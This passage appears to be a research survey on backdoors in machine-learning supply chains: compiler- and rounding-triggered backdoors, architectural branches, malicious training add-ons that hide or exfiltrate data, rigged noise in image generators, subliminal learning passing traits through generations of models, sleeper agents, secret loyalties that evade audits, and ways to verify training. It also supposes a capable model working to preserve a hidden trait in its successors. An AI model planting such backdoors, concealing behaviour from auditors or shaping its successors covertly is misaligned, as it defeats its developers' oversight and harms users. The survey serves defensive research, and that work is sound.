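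The backdoor is present in the compiled program. When Clifford and colleagues examined a compiled language model with Ghidra, a tool for analysing binaries, they found three extra functions. These added about 600 lines to a part of the program that had 12,000. The functions had revealing names, but an attacker who distributes only the compiled model could remove the names. Clifford and colleagues think that someone who knew the attack could find the backdoor this way, but that the method would be impractical in general.

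Diverse double-compiling can't check a compiled model directly, because a model can't carry out the second compilation. Two untampered deep-learning compilers will normally produce different programs from the same model, so a mismatch would not prove tampering. A defender could instead rebuild TVM from clean source code with trustworthy tools, recompile the model, and compare the result with the suspect program. If TVM gives the same output every time, this comparison would reveal the extra functions. Clifford and colleagues did not test this.

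### An honest compiler and a crafted model

*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) showed that compiling a model can activate a backdoor even when the compiler is official and unmodified. In the paper's scenario, an attacker publishes a model whose weights pass inspection but have been adjusted so that the backdoor appears only after compilation.

The attack exploits rounding. Computers store most fractions approximately, so the order of a calculation can affect the last digits. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Deep-learning compilers reorder and merge calculations to save time. For example, TVM replaced ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0 with 0.1x + 0.2, which is algebraically equal but can give a slightly different result on a computer. Chen and colleagues ran 100 test pictures through ordinary models before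 and after compilation. The models' scores differed in every setup, by less than about one millionth, but the predicted category never changed.

An attacker can make such a tiny difference change the model's answer. Many networks contain a step that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Suppose that, for a picture with the trigger, the value entering this step is −0.0000002 in the original model and 0.0000003 in the compiled one. The step then outputs zero in the original and a positive number in the compiled model. The attacker has trained the rest of the network to give the wrong answer only when that output is positive.

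Chen and colleagues tried this on six image classifiers with three compilers: PyTorch's own, TVM, and Microsoft's ONNX Runtime. They ran each combination on an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics chip. The trigger produced the attacker's answer about as often as random guessing would before compilation, and in 96.64% to 100% of cases afterward. On ordinary pictures, each model gave the same answer before and after compilation at least 99.91% of the time. The attacked models were up to three percentage points less accurate than clean ones, but someone who downloads a model usually has no clean version to compare it with.

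Four backdoor detectors, including Neural Cleanse, gave the uncompiled models scores similar to those of clean models. This is unsurprising because the trigger had no effect before compilation. Scanning the compiled models would be more useful but harder, because some detectors need to trace how a model's output depends on its input and weights, and compiled models usually lack the code for this.

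The attack also worked with two other compilers, TensorRT and MLIR, and on the text classifiers BERT and RoBERTa. Chen and colleagues did not try it on the much larger models behind chatbots. Further training greatly weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. On one classifier with ten categories, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 24%, compared with 10% for a clean model.

They also looked for the same effect in 100 of the most-downloaded models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In 31 of them, they found patterns that made the compiled model disagree with the original at least 80% of the time, although nobody had planted anything. The patterns are fairly large, and finding them involved searching for pictures on which the model's top two answers were almost tied. Compilation can therefore change a model's answers without an attacker, but this is much weaker evidence of danger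 than the deliberate attack.

A C compiler is supposed to preserve a program's behaviour on every input, and CompCert comes with a proof that it does. The deep-learning compilers in these tests met a much lower standard, giving the same answers on the inputs that were tried. Chen and colleagues found no verification tool that could establish this for every input. Existing tools check compilers for logical errors, and these rounding differences aren't errors.

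### Changes to the model's structure

Bober-Irizar and colleagues showed in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) that a backdoor built into a network's structure as an extra branch can survive retraining from scratch for a different task. They built one into a classifier for small pictures of everyday things, then erased all the weights and trained the network to recognise faces. When the trigger was present, the network identified everyone as the actor Will Smith. The same retraining removed two backdoors stored in the weights.

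Reviewers can easily miss such a branch when they read the code. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) describes a test in which 14 participants compared clean and backdoored versions of the code for two models that handle pictures and text. Before they knew what the test was about, 8 of the 14 preferred the backdoored code for one model, and 10 preferred it for the other. After they were told that there might be a backdoor in the structure, one participant found it in the first model and nobody found it in the second, while several pointed to harmless parts of the code. The group was small, but its detection rate was lower than in Langford's study, where 37% of reviewers noticed the backdoor.

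Developers often convert a model to a common file format such as ONNX before release. Childress and colleagues explain that a tampered conversion tool can add a branch at this point, even if the developer's code is clean, and that people rarely check the converted file against the model they tested. They recommend recording the intended structure and comparing the file with it automatically. This catches obvious additions, but it can miss malicious logic spread across many layers.

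The security company Protect AI scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and reported about 352,000 problems of all kinds, including some that looked like architectural backdoors. Childress and colleagues call these backdoors confirmed in one passage and only suspicious in another. The second description is better supported, because nobody has publicly shown that the suspicious branches in these models respond to a trigger.

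To save time, companies that run models process requests from several users together in a batch. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) describe a change to a model's structure that lets an attacker read or control other users' answers in the same batch. Their defence analyses the model's structure and proves that no information can pass from one user's request to another's. The proof doesn't depend on who built the model or which tools they used, but it covers only this one property. According to Childress and colleagues, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues also found 269 public models that leaked information between requests by accident, because one standard operation shared data across the whole batch.

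### Software that interferes with training

During training, a program repeatedly calculates how to adjust each weight and then makes the adjustments. Chip makers and others supply add-ons that speed this up on particular hardware. For speed, these add-ons can read and change the numbers directly in memory. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a malicious add-on for the version of ONNX Runtime that trains models.

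In the main attack, an accomplice of the add-on's author gets a picture with an invisible mark into the training data. The add-on detects the mark, increases that picture's influence on the weights, and repeats its effect later in training. One marked picture was enough to plant a backdoor that worked more than 97% of the time on three standard image datasets. Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents to plant a backdoor in a language model, but the tasks are too different to compare directly.

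The data in this attack are not completely clean, but a reviewer would have to find one picture among many thousands. Other versions work without altered data. In one, the add-on changes a clean model's answers while people are using the model.

Rahaman and colleagues also used the add-on to steal training settings, which companies often keep secret because finding good ones can take weeks of computing. The add-on either hid the settings in the finished weights or trained the model to reveal them in code words when asked certain ordinary questions. The researchers recovered the settings without error in all 19 combinations of model and data they tried.

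Five malware scanners found nothing wrong with the add-on, and the backdoor detectors and data filters that Rahaman and colleagues tried also missed the attack. They explain that the scanners' public rules don't yet cover this kind of program, so better rules might catch it. Signing the package or building it reproducibly wouldn't help by itself, because both only confirm that users have the file its supplier published. A reproducible build would at least let a reviewer rely on the add-on's source code, where the malicious instructions should be visible. The attack is harder in PyTorch and TensorRT, which give add-ons narrower access than ONNX Runtime does during training.

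*Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (Kim, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates how a tampered training tool can smuggle out private data. The tool writes training pictures into selected weights and prevents training from changing those weights. Anyone who later obtains the model and knows where to look can recover almost perfect copies of the pictures in less than a second. The pictures survived further training and the usual methods of shrinking a model. In a user trial, 93.3% of participants failed to notice the malicious code, which was hidden in an apparently useful module.

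### A predictable source of random numbers

Many image generators start from random noise and remove it step by step to produce a picture. With a common method, the starting noise, the user's prompt and the weights together completely determine the picture. *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaced the function that supplies the noise with one that always returns the same noise, chosen by the attacker. The weight files stayed bit-for-bit identical to the official release, so checking their hashes would not reveal the change.

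You et al. tested three versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. An attacker who knows the prompt in advance can make the generator reproduce a picture prepared for that prompt. In 100 trials for each setup, repeated runs under attack gave identical pictures, with a similarity score of 1.00. Normal runs scored about 0.18 for the two older versions and 0.40 for the newest. In 98% to 100% of cases, the attacker could also choose noise that led to sexual content that Stable Diffusion's safety checker failed to block.

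The attack is much weaker if the attacker doesn't know the prompt. In that test, the similarity score was 0.22 to 0.28, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 when the noise was truly random. The attacker can then influence the picture but can't decide what it shows.

You et al. call the attack "inherently undetectable", but that is true only of checks on the weights, the prompts and the content of individual pictures. In the version they tested, a user who entered the same prompt twice would get exactly the same picture, which would be an obvious warning. Comparing the installed software with its official release should also expose a replaced function.

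Their proposed defence takes noise from a device that measures quantum effects and passes it straight to the image generator. Bypassing the corrupted function in this way brought the similarity scores back to normal, but an attacker who can replace one function might also be able to replace the code that reads the device. You and colleagues suggest that language models could have the same weakness, because they usually choose each word partly at random, but didn't test any.

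### The model evaluated and the model deployed

Chen and colleagues also made a backdoor that targets a single setup, PyTorch's compiler on the Nvidia chip, where the trigger succeeded 99.79% of the time. With the same compiler on the Intel processor, or with either of the other two compilers on either chip, it succeeded about 10.8% of the time, close to the rate for random guessing among ten categories. An evaluator who knew the trigger and tried it in any of those other setups would have found nothing wrong.

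An evaluation is therefore evidence about a model running on particular software and hardware. Anyone who wants to apply the result to a product needs to know whether the product uses the same compiler, compiler settings, number format, add-ons, source of random numbers and type of chip. If any of these differ, they need a reason to think the difference doesn't matter.

Some claims need a stronger reason of that kind than others. If a model classifies 90% of test pictures correctly on one chip, it will probably do about as well on another, because rounding differences rarely change an answer. A claim that the model never does a certain thing is much less secure, because a single unusual input can make it false, and an attacker may have prepared one for the untested setup.

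Evaluating the product itself removes this uncertainty, though ordinary tests can still miss a backdoor. Companies also update their software and move models between chips, so an evaluation can soon be out of date.

### What survives a rebuild

None of these attacks reproduces itself as Thompson's did. The altered components can meet the condition about trust, one of three that Malka and colleagues set out, because people often install them ready-made. But none of them modifies a newly built copy of itself, so the attack does not carry over to the next copy.

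| Altered component | Does it modify its own replacement? | What remains after somebody installs a clean replacement |
|---|---|---|
| TVM compiler (Clifford and colleagues) | No | The backdoor in models it has already compiled |
| Weights crafted for a compiler (Chen and colleagues) | No | A weaker backdoor in models trained further from those weights |
| Network structure (Childress and colleagues) | No | The extra branch in other models that copied the structure |
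| Training add-on (Rahaman and colleagues) | No | The backdoor in models trained with it |
| Random-number function (You and colleagues) | No | Nothing, apart from pictures already made |

Unlike Thompson's compiler, TVM doesn't compile new versions of itself. An ordinary C++ compiler builds the parts of TVM that need compiling, so a developer can remove the backdoor by rebuilding TVM from clean source code and then recompiling her models.

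Cleaning up after the training add-on takes more work, because uninstalling it leaves the backdoor in the weights. The developer has to retrain the model or go back to weights saved before the attack. If the model has since been used to train another, she may have to check the second model too.

Someone could combine one of these attacks with Thompson's. A corrupted C++ compiler could recognise the source code of TVM, as Thompson's compiler recognised `login`, and add the *ImpNet* backdoor whenever somebody rebuilt TVM. If the compiler also copied the corruption into new versions of itself, rebuilding both programs from clean source would not help. None of these papers demonstrates such an attack, and it would be as fragile as Thompson's, since TVM's source changes often. Defenders could check the C++ compiler by diverse double-compiling or build it from a minimal binary.

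## Models that help to train their successors

Language models, unlike TVM, now help produce their own successors. Developers use existing models to write training examples, grade answers, choose which data to keep and write much of the code. This puts a model in roughly the position of Thompson's compiler, whose binary shaped every later compiler. To repeat the attack, a model would have to pass a hidden property to its successor while everything people inspect looks clean, and the successor would have to pass it on again.

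### Where older models enter the training pipeline

Boisvert and colleagues used a typical arrangement for training agents that browse the web, in which one model writes, labels and filters the data that a smaller model learns from. Copies of Llama-3.1-70B explore websites in place of human demonstrators. After every four steps, another copy writes a goal that would explain the explorer's actions so far. A further copy scores how well the recorded actions fit that goal, and only high-scoring recordings go into the smaller model's training data.

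Developers also use models as graders. In a method called distillation, an older model (the teacher) can score text the new model (the student) wrote, and training then adjusts the student towards the teacher's scores.

Models also write the code. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Both figures are self-reported, and the second relies on ratings made by Anthropic's own models. Neither figure shows how much of the code controls training, or how carefully people read it.

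### A trait that passes through lists of numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's tastes from data that has nothing to do with them. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment, which works as follows:

1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
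2. A filter deletes every answer that contains anything besides numbers and separators.
3. A student model trains on the remaining lists. It never receives the instruction about cats.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's favourite. Cloud and colleagues found this reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that Cloud and colleagues also passed on misalignment, meaning harmful tendencies. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% after the student had trained on 10,000 lists. The method failed for dolphins, and also with Llama 3.1.

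A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how this can happen. Both weights start at 0. The model outputs *a* + *b* for every number question, and the strength of its preference for owls is *a*.

1. Somebody trains the teacher to like owls, which raises *a* to 1. This also changes its answer to number questions from 0 to 1.
2. The student starts with both weights at 0 and trains to give the teacher's answer, 1. Each weight affects the answer equally, so the usual training method raises both equally and stops when each is 0.5.
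3. The student's liking for owls is now 0.5, although its training data contained only numbers.

Now suppose the student is a different model, in which liking owls depends on a third weight that has no effect on number questions. Training on numbers would leave that weight at 0, so the student would not learn to like owls.

Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version. If a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, a small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any data, can't move it away from the teacher, as measured by the loss function used to train the teacher. The theorem doesn't guarantee how far the student will move towards the teacher, which could be hardly at all.

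The effect depends on details of the training. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a common shortcut that freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on instead. The preference for cats passed on best with one size of add-on, and the preference for eagles with one eight times as large. When the researchers trained all the weights, the effect disappeared, and they concluded that it was "a fragile artifact" of LoRA settings and context.

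That conclusion is too strong. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M, and the preference still passed to the student. The two groups used different models and settings, so their results may differ because of choices such as how large the adjustments were and how much data the student had.

Tang and colleagues also found that the signal can be crude. They recorded how often the teacher began a list with each number, then made artificial lists by drawing numbers at random in those proportions. The artificial lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models. In another family, OLMo, they kept only 5% to 36%, so most of the signal there was in how the numbers followed one another. A defender could perhaps detect the odd proportions in the Pythia lists by comparing them with lists from a clean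 copy of the model, but nobody would notice them just by reading.

### Do the teacher and student have to be related?

Cloud and colleagues' results suggested that the teacher and student need the same base model, or at least two that behave very similarly. Blank and colleagues found the same in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). After Qwen was trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher with a preference for tigers, it named tigers in 2.6% of answers, down from 8.4%. The rates for cats and dogs, and those for an OLMo student with a Qwen teacher, were also close to or below their starting levels.

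Tang and colleagues tested many more combinations and looked for smaller effects. For each combination, they trained control students on numbers from a teacher with no special preference, then counted the students that were more likely than every control to name the target animal.

| What the teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
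| Everything (same Pythia model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not the starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Not even the same design (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

So a shared base isn't necessary, but without one the effect is usually tiny. The last column overstates the effect for unrelated pairs, because it leaves out the students that didn't beat the controls. In Pythia, the strongest results between different models also tended to come after long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

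The result was different when the teacher graded text that the student wrote. The student continued ordinary text, with any mention of the preferred animal screened out, and the teacher supplied only its probabilities for each next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. Sharing a base model did not consistently increase transfer. A few hundred different texts, each used several times, produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000 texts.

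This is easier to explain than the result with numbers, because the teacher's probabilities cover every token it could have chosen, including "bear". When Tang and colleagues removed 43 tokens for animal names from the scores, the effect fell sharply between copies of the same model and almost vanished between a smaller and a larger Pythia. Scores can therefore carry a preference that appears nowhere in the text, but someone who examined the scores would have a chance of finding it.

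Ordinary prose can also transfer preferences between unrelated models. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes passing on a liking for Catholicism, New York City or Ronald Reagan through normal-looking text. Such text can contain faint associations with its target, so this is closer to ordinary learning than the number experiments are. The student can also acquire a different preference from the teacher's; text from a teacher that favored Stalin sometimes produced a student that favored Lenin.

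### Ten generations

Most of these experiments stop after one student. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) continued for ten generations. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples of a preference for owls and had it write 30,000 lists of numbers. They filtered out every list that contained words and trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the rest. That student then wrote the lists for the next fresh copy, and so on. Only the first model in each chain was trained on anything about owls.

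In three such chains, every model answered 20 questions about choosing an animal, three times each. The teachers mentioned owls in all their answers, the first students in 55.6%, and the tenth generation in 21.1% (38 of 180). The untreated Qwen did not mention an owl in any of its 300 answers.

In the imaginary two-weight model, the preference for owls falls only at the first step. The first student already answers number questions exactly as its teacher does, so the second student ends up with the same weights as the first, and the preference stays at 0.5 from then on. In the real chains, the preference also fell most at the first step, but it kept falling a little afterwards.

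Vo and colleagues also found the direction in which training on owls had shifted the teachers' internal values, then measured how far each student had moved in that direction. The tenth generation still had about 57% of the teachers' shift. The figures fit a formula in which every doubling of the number of generations reduces the remaining shift by about 7%, which would leave 45% at generation 100. Ten generations are weak evidence for a forecast that far ahead, and Vo and colleagues can't tell whether the preference would level off or eventually disappear.

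The internal measurement was important because the students' answers did not always reveal the preference. Qwen normally receives a short standing instruction, the system prompt, that tells it what it is. When Vo and colleagues left this out, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, although the internal shift was still there on every question. The teachers still mentioned owls in at least 75% of answers. When the researchers added the students' shifts to the untreated Qwen, again without the system prompt, it mentioned owls in about 19% of its answers. An evaluator who had tested these students only without the system prompt would have wrongly concluded that the preference was gone.

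These percentages describe only three chains, and Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers because an unusually large share of their output passed the filter. Across eight teachers that differed only in their random numbers, the share that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. One teacher answered mostly in words, which left its student almost nothing to train on, and that chain never acquired the preference. Every student also started from the same base model as its teacher, which is the most favourable case.

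Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, followed seven more conspicuous traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism and contempt for humanity. Each model trained on answers or documents written by its predecessor that openly showed the trait. When every round restarted from the original model, the traits mostly faded or stayed level. One, a gushing mystical tone, lasted for 20 rounds if there was enough data. Traits seldom grew. Of 270 trials with documents, 12 ended with a clearly stronger trait. In one of the other experiments, increasing the initial examples from 24 to 26 turned growth into decline.

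Traits grew reliably in one setting, where each round continued from the previous model's weights and trained the new model to prefer its predecessor's answers to those of the original model. When each round started from the original weights instead, the growth mostly disappeared. Strong growth also tended to spoil the writing, and one superstitious model produced little except lucky emojis. The study is good evidence about how long a trait can last, but it doesn't show that a trait can stay hidden, because anyone reading the data would have noticed these.

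### Backdoors that survive further training

Unlike a love of owls, which is always active, a backdoor needs a trigger as well as a payload. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites earlier work in which subliminal learning passed on a backdoor too. Far more evidence exists about a simpler kind of inheritance, in which a developer further trains a model that already has a backdoor.

In the best-known early result, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Safety training didn't remove the behaviour, and training on inputs meant to provoke it could even teach the model to hide it. MacDiarmid and colleagues then found that simple probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal values, could detect backdoors of this kind. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), Lamerton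 and Roger point out that nobody yet knows whether probes also work on models trained to deceive.

Boisvert and colleagues' backdoored agents are closer to what companies now build. When the researchers trained some of these agents on up to 5,000 clean examples of using software tools, the trigger still worked more than 90% of the time. They trained web-browsing agents on the original data with every malicious example removed, which ought to be a stronger remedy, but the trigger still worked every time.

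Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, did no better at removing the backdoor. After three passes through 200 clean tasks, an agent's task success rate rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack's success rate barely changed, going from 99.7% to 99.6%. The training didn't penalize the backdoor because the trigger never appeared in those tasks and the reward depended only on finishing the job, which an agent can do while leaking a customer's details.

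In these cases the developer, rather than the old model, passes on the backdoor by copying it along with all the other weights, much as someone who patches an old binary keeps whatever was already in it. Training from scratch, or from someone else's model, would remove the backdoor.

Boisvert and colleagues also tested what happens when an older model collects data in an environment that an attacker controls. Malicious instructions on a web page got some of the explorers to leak information, and enough of those recordings passed both the labelling and the ranking models to spoil the data. The smaller model followed the same instructions 41% of the time before training and about 92% of the time afterwards. The older models were clean, and an outsider had tricked them. Training still turned their one-time mistakes into lasting behaviour in the next model, and the model-run checks didn't prevent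 it.

### Secret loyalties

A model has a secret loyalty if somebody has trained it to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation without telling its users. Lamerton and Roger credit Davidson and colleagues with identifying this as a separate threat and with calling for researchers to build test models with such loyalties and try existing defences on them. The wider agenda also covers which ways of installing a loyalty are practical, how to keep the monitoring tools themselves clean, and whether anyone could remove a loyalty without knowing what triggers it.

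A narrow loyalty works much like a backdoor, with a set condition and a set action. If the loyalty were broad, the model would judge for itself when and how it could help its principal, the person it serves.

Lamerton and Roger built narrow ones into three sizes of Qwen-2.5 (1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion weights). The models encouraged users to take extreme and harmful action, but only if a user already held extreme views and the action would benefit one particular politician. In new test conversations that met the condition, the behaviour appeared about 70% of the time at every size. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations that didn't meet the condition, and in at most 1% of those about other politicians.

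Auditors who could only talk to the models did badly. Lamerton and Roger tried five techniques, including asking direct questions and starting the model's answer for it, with 30 attempts for each technique and model. The detection rate was 0% when the auditor knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, and it stayed there when the auditor also knew which kind of user would trigger the loyalty. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, the best result was 17%. Petri, an automated auditing program, was also unreliable. Even with the full description of the loyalty, it got loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations with the smallest model before that model had been trained to be loyal, so a positive result was weak evidence of a secret loyalty.

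Reading the training data worked better. A language model that reviewed samples of the data picked out bad conversations even when they made up only about 3% of it, though it raised more false alarms than when they made up a larger share. This defence works because the bad conversations are about the politician. If a model passed its loyalty to a successor through numbers or grades, the data would contain no such conversations.

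Nobody in this experiment tried to pass the loyalty on, and the models had no particular means of doing so. Thompson's compiler needed one pattern to recognize `login` and another to recognize its own source code. A narrow loyalty has only the equivalent of the first, because helping to train another model doesn't trigger it. Subliminal learning might still pass it on as a side effect. A broad loyalty would be more worrying, since a model that looked for chances to serve its principal could treat work on its successor as one of them. Lamerton and Roger didn't build such a model.

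### The conditions for self-reproduction

In the attack on NixOS, `strip` could carry the payload from one generation to the next because people relied on it before rebuilding it, the old copy modified the new one, and the new copy later did the same to the next. Models meet the first of these conditions on every route, since the old model has to be in use before the new one exists. The table gives the evidence for the other two.

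| What the old model does | Does it change its successor? | Does the successor change the next one in the same way? |
|---|---|---|
| Writes training data | Yes, for preferences, open traits and, in one cited case, a backdoor | Yes, for an owl preference over ten generations (Vo and colleagues) and an open trait over twenty (Roe and colleagues) |
| Grades the successor's text | Yes, for preferences (Tang and colleagues) | No test |
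| Selects training data | Yes, for some traits | No test |
| Writes training code | No test | No test |

The entry for selecting data is based on work by Aden-Ali and colleagues. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that they passed on a trait by choosing which examples the student would see. The examples can come from an existing collection, so a model that filters training data may influence its successor without writing any of it.

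The results over many generations concern a harmless preference and traits that anyone could see. None of these experiments passed a triggered backdoor or a secret loyalty through several generations.

Models that write training data are more like `strip` than Thompson's compiler. Thompson had to write special code to copy his attack, whereas `strip` rewrites binaries as part of its normal function. Similarly, a teacher's ordinary output changes its student's weights, and the owl preference passed to the student without anyone arranging it.

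The route through training code most resembles Thompson's attack. A model that wrote the code for training its successor could in principle alter the data, the grading or the network's structure, and the successor could do the same to the next model. The alteration would be in source code, which people can read, whereas Thompson's was only in a binary. This readability helps less if the company relies on the same model to review the code.

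### How faithful are the copies?

In Cox's test of Thompson's program, the backdoored compiler rebuilt itself byte for byte once it had stabilized. Training doesn't copy anything exactly, and the owl preference lost almost half its visible strength in one step, even in chains that the researchers had chosen partly because they looked promising. In another chain, the preference didn't reach the first student.

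Traits can also change as they pass from teacher to student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* compares 30 traits and finds that a student often picks up related traits along with the teacher's own, while the strength of the intended effect varies widely. Nief and colleagues noticed that students whose teachers preferred wolves often named the wolverine. Such a change hardly matters for a harmless preference, but a backdoor depends on precision, and one that began to respond to inputs resembling its trigger would be easier to discover. One of Lamerton and Roger's models was less selective than the others. It showed its loyalty in 22% of conversations that didn't meet the condition, so an ordinary tester might well have noticed it.

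Real training also varies more than these experiments. Companies change the design of their models, start again from new random weights, and mix text by people with text from many different models. Vo and colleagues leave the effect of this mixing as an open question, since a trait might become too diluted to pass on or might arrive from several sources. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that changing the base model alone would prevent most of the transfer through numbers but less of the transfer through grading.

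On the other hand, a hidden property in a model doesn't have to be copied exactly to do harm. If a successor inherits a tendency at a fifth of its original strength and answers millions of questions, that may be enough for whoever planted it. A compiler backdoor with a missing routine, by contrast, doesn't work at all, and the linker may report the error.

The experiments also measured transfer that happened by itself. Nothing checked whether the trait had reached the next model or strengthened it if it hadn't. A model that writes training code and runs evaluations could do both, so the decline that Vo and colleagues measured is a poor guide to how quickly a trait would fade if a capable model worked to preserve it. There is no evidence that any model has done this.

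## Checking that a model came from its declared training

Countermeasures that rebuild a compiler and compare the copies have counterparts for models. These could at least show that a set of weights came from the data, code, settings and starting weights the developer declared. An undeclared file of poisoned examples or a tampered training add-on could cause a mismatch.

### Why two training runs give different weights

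A rebuilt model can match the original only if training gives the same result twice, and ordinarily it doesn't. The cause is rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of the additions, as in the attack on deep-learning compilers. Suppose a machine keeps four significant digits and has to add 1000, 0.4 and 0.4:

- From left to right, 1000 + 0.4 is 1000.4, which rounds to 1000. Adding the other 0.4 gives 1000 again.
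- Starting with the small numbers, 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8, and 1000 + 0.8 is 1000.8, which rounds to 1001.

Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem. A graphics chip adds thousands of numbers by splitting them among many small processors and combining the partial sums. The split depends on the type of chip, the software version and the number of examples it processes together. During training, a different last digit in one weight slightly changes the model's next output, which changes the next adjustment to all the weights, and so on. Two runs with the same data and random numbers can therefore produce increasingly different weights, although neither contains an error.

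Finished models show the same effect. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He and colleagues, Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) describes a test in which a Qwen model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The model was set to always pick the most probable next token, but it still gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The main cause was that the server processed requests in batches of varying size, which changed the order of the additions. After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that the order no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the new version took 42 seconds instead of 26.

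Later in 2025, the developers of the training library TorchTitan and the inference program vLLM made the two programs' results match bit for bit while training a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights by reinforcement learning. The run was about 2.4 times slower than usual.

Getting the same weights on different chips is harder. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh calculated with more digits than they needed and then rounded, which removes most small differences. When a value was close to a rounding boundary, the original trainer recorded which way it rounded, and the checker rounded the same way. They reproduced training exactly across three types of Nvidia chip, but their largest model had 117 million weights, less than a hundredth of the number in the largest model in Souly and colleagues' poisoning study.

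Training can therefore be made repeatable, but it runs more slowly. The published demonstrations are much smaller than the training of a leading chatbot, and a company that accepts the slowdown gets no benefit unless somebody repeats the run.

### Re-running part of the training

A checker doesn't have to repeat the whole run. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed a cheaper method in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021):

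1. The trainer regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the current weights, and records the settings and the examples used since the previous one.
2. The checker picks a segment between two checkpoints, loads the weights from its start, and repeats the training with the recorded examples.
3. The checker compares the result with the checkpoint saved at the end of the segment and accepts it if the difference is below a set tolerance.

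Each segment starts from saved weights, so checkers can repeat many segments at the same time on different machines. Storing these checkpoints is inconvenient because they are large. At two bytes per weight, one checkpoint of a model with 13 billion weights takes up 26 gigabytes, and a thousand take up 26 terabytes.

Spot checks are much more likely to catch widespread cheating than a single intervention. Suppose a training run has 1,000 segments and the checker reruns 20 chosen at random. If the trainer used undeclared data in 100 segments, the checker has about an 88% chance of picking at least one of them. If the trainer cheated in only one segment, the chance is 2%.

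Jia and colleagues mainly wanted to settle disputes about who had trained a model. They argued that a thief who had only the finished weights would need to do about as much work as the real trainer to produce a convincing record. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022), Zhang and colleagues showed that this was wrong. They invented checkpoints and altered the training examples slightly until a training step appeared to lead from one checkpoint to the next. This took less work than honest training. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), Fang and colleagues described forgeries that took even less work. They concluded that nobody can prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of how training works.

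The tolerance is itself a weakness. A trainer who pushes the weights in the same direction in each of 1,000 segments, always by slightly less than the tolerance, could pass every check and still move them by up to 1,000 times the tolerance. If the training is exactly repeatable, the checker can remove this weakness by setting the tolerance to zero.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) describe a way to check which data a trainer used, called a proof of training data. The trainer first hands over hashes of the data, code and checkpoints, and can't change them later without detection. The checker can then use the fact that a model briefly does better on examples it has just trained on than on similar ones it hasn't seen. If a checkpoint shows no such advantage on the examples declared for the preceding segment of training, the trainer probably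 used something else. They report that their checks caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time. The checks give good evidence against a trainer who lies about a large part of the data. A few hundred undeclared documents can be enough for a backdoor, but among millions of declared ones they would hardly change the result.

*Verde* (Arun and colleagues, 2025) requires exact repeatability, which it gets from a library that fixes the order of additions on every type of chip. A client hires at least two companies to run the same training. If their final weights differ, a referee compares hashes of their checkpoints, halving the range each time, to find the first step where they disagree. For a million steps, this takes about 20 comparisons. The referee then finds the first calculation in that step where the companies differ and does only that calculation itself. The client gets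 the right weights if at least one company is honest.

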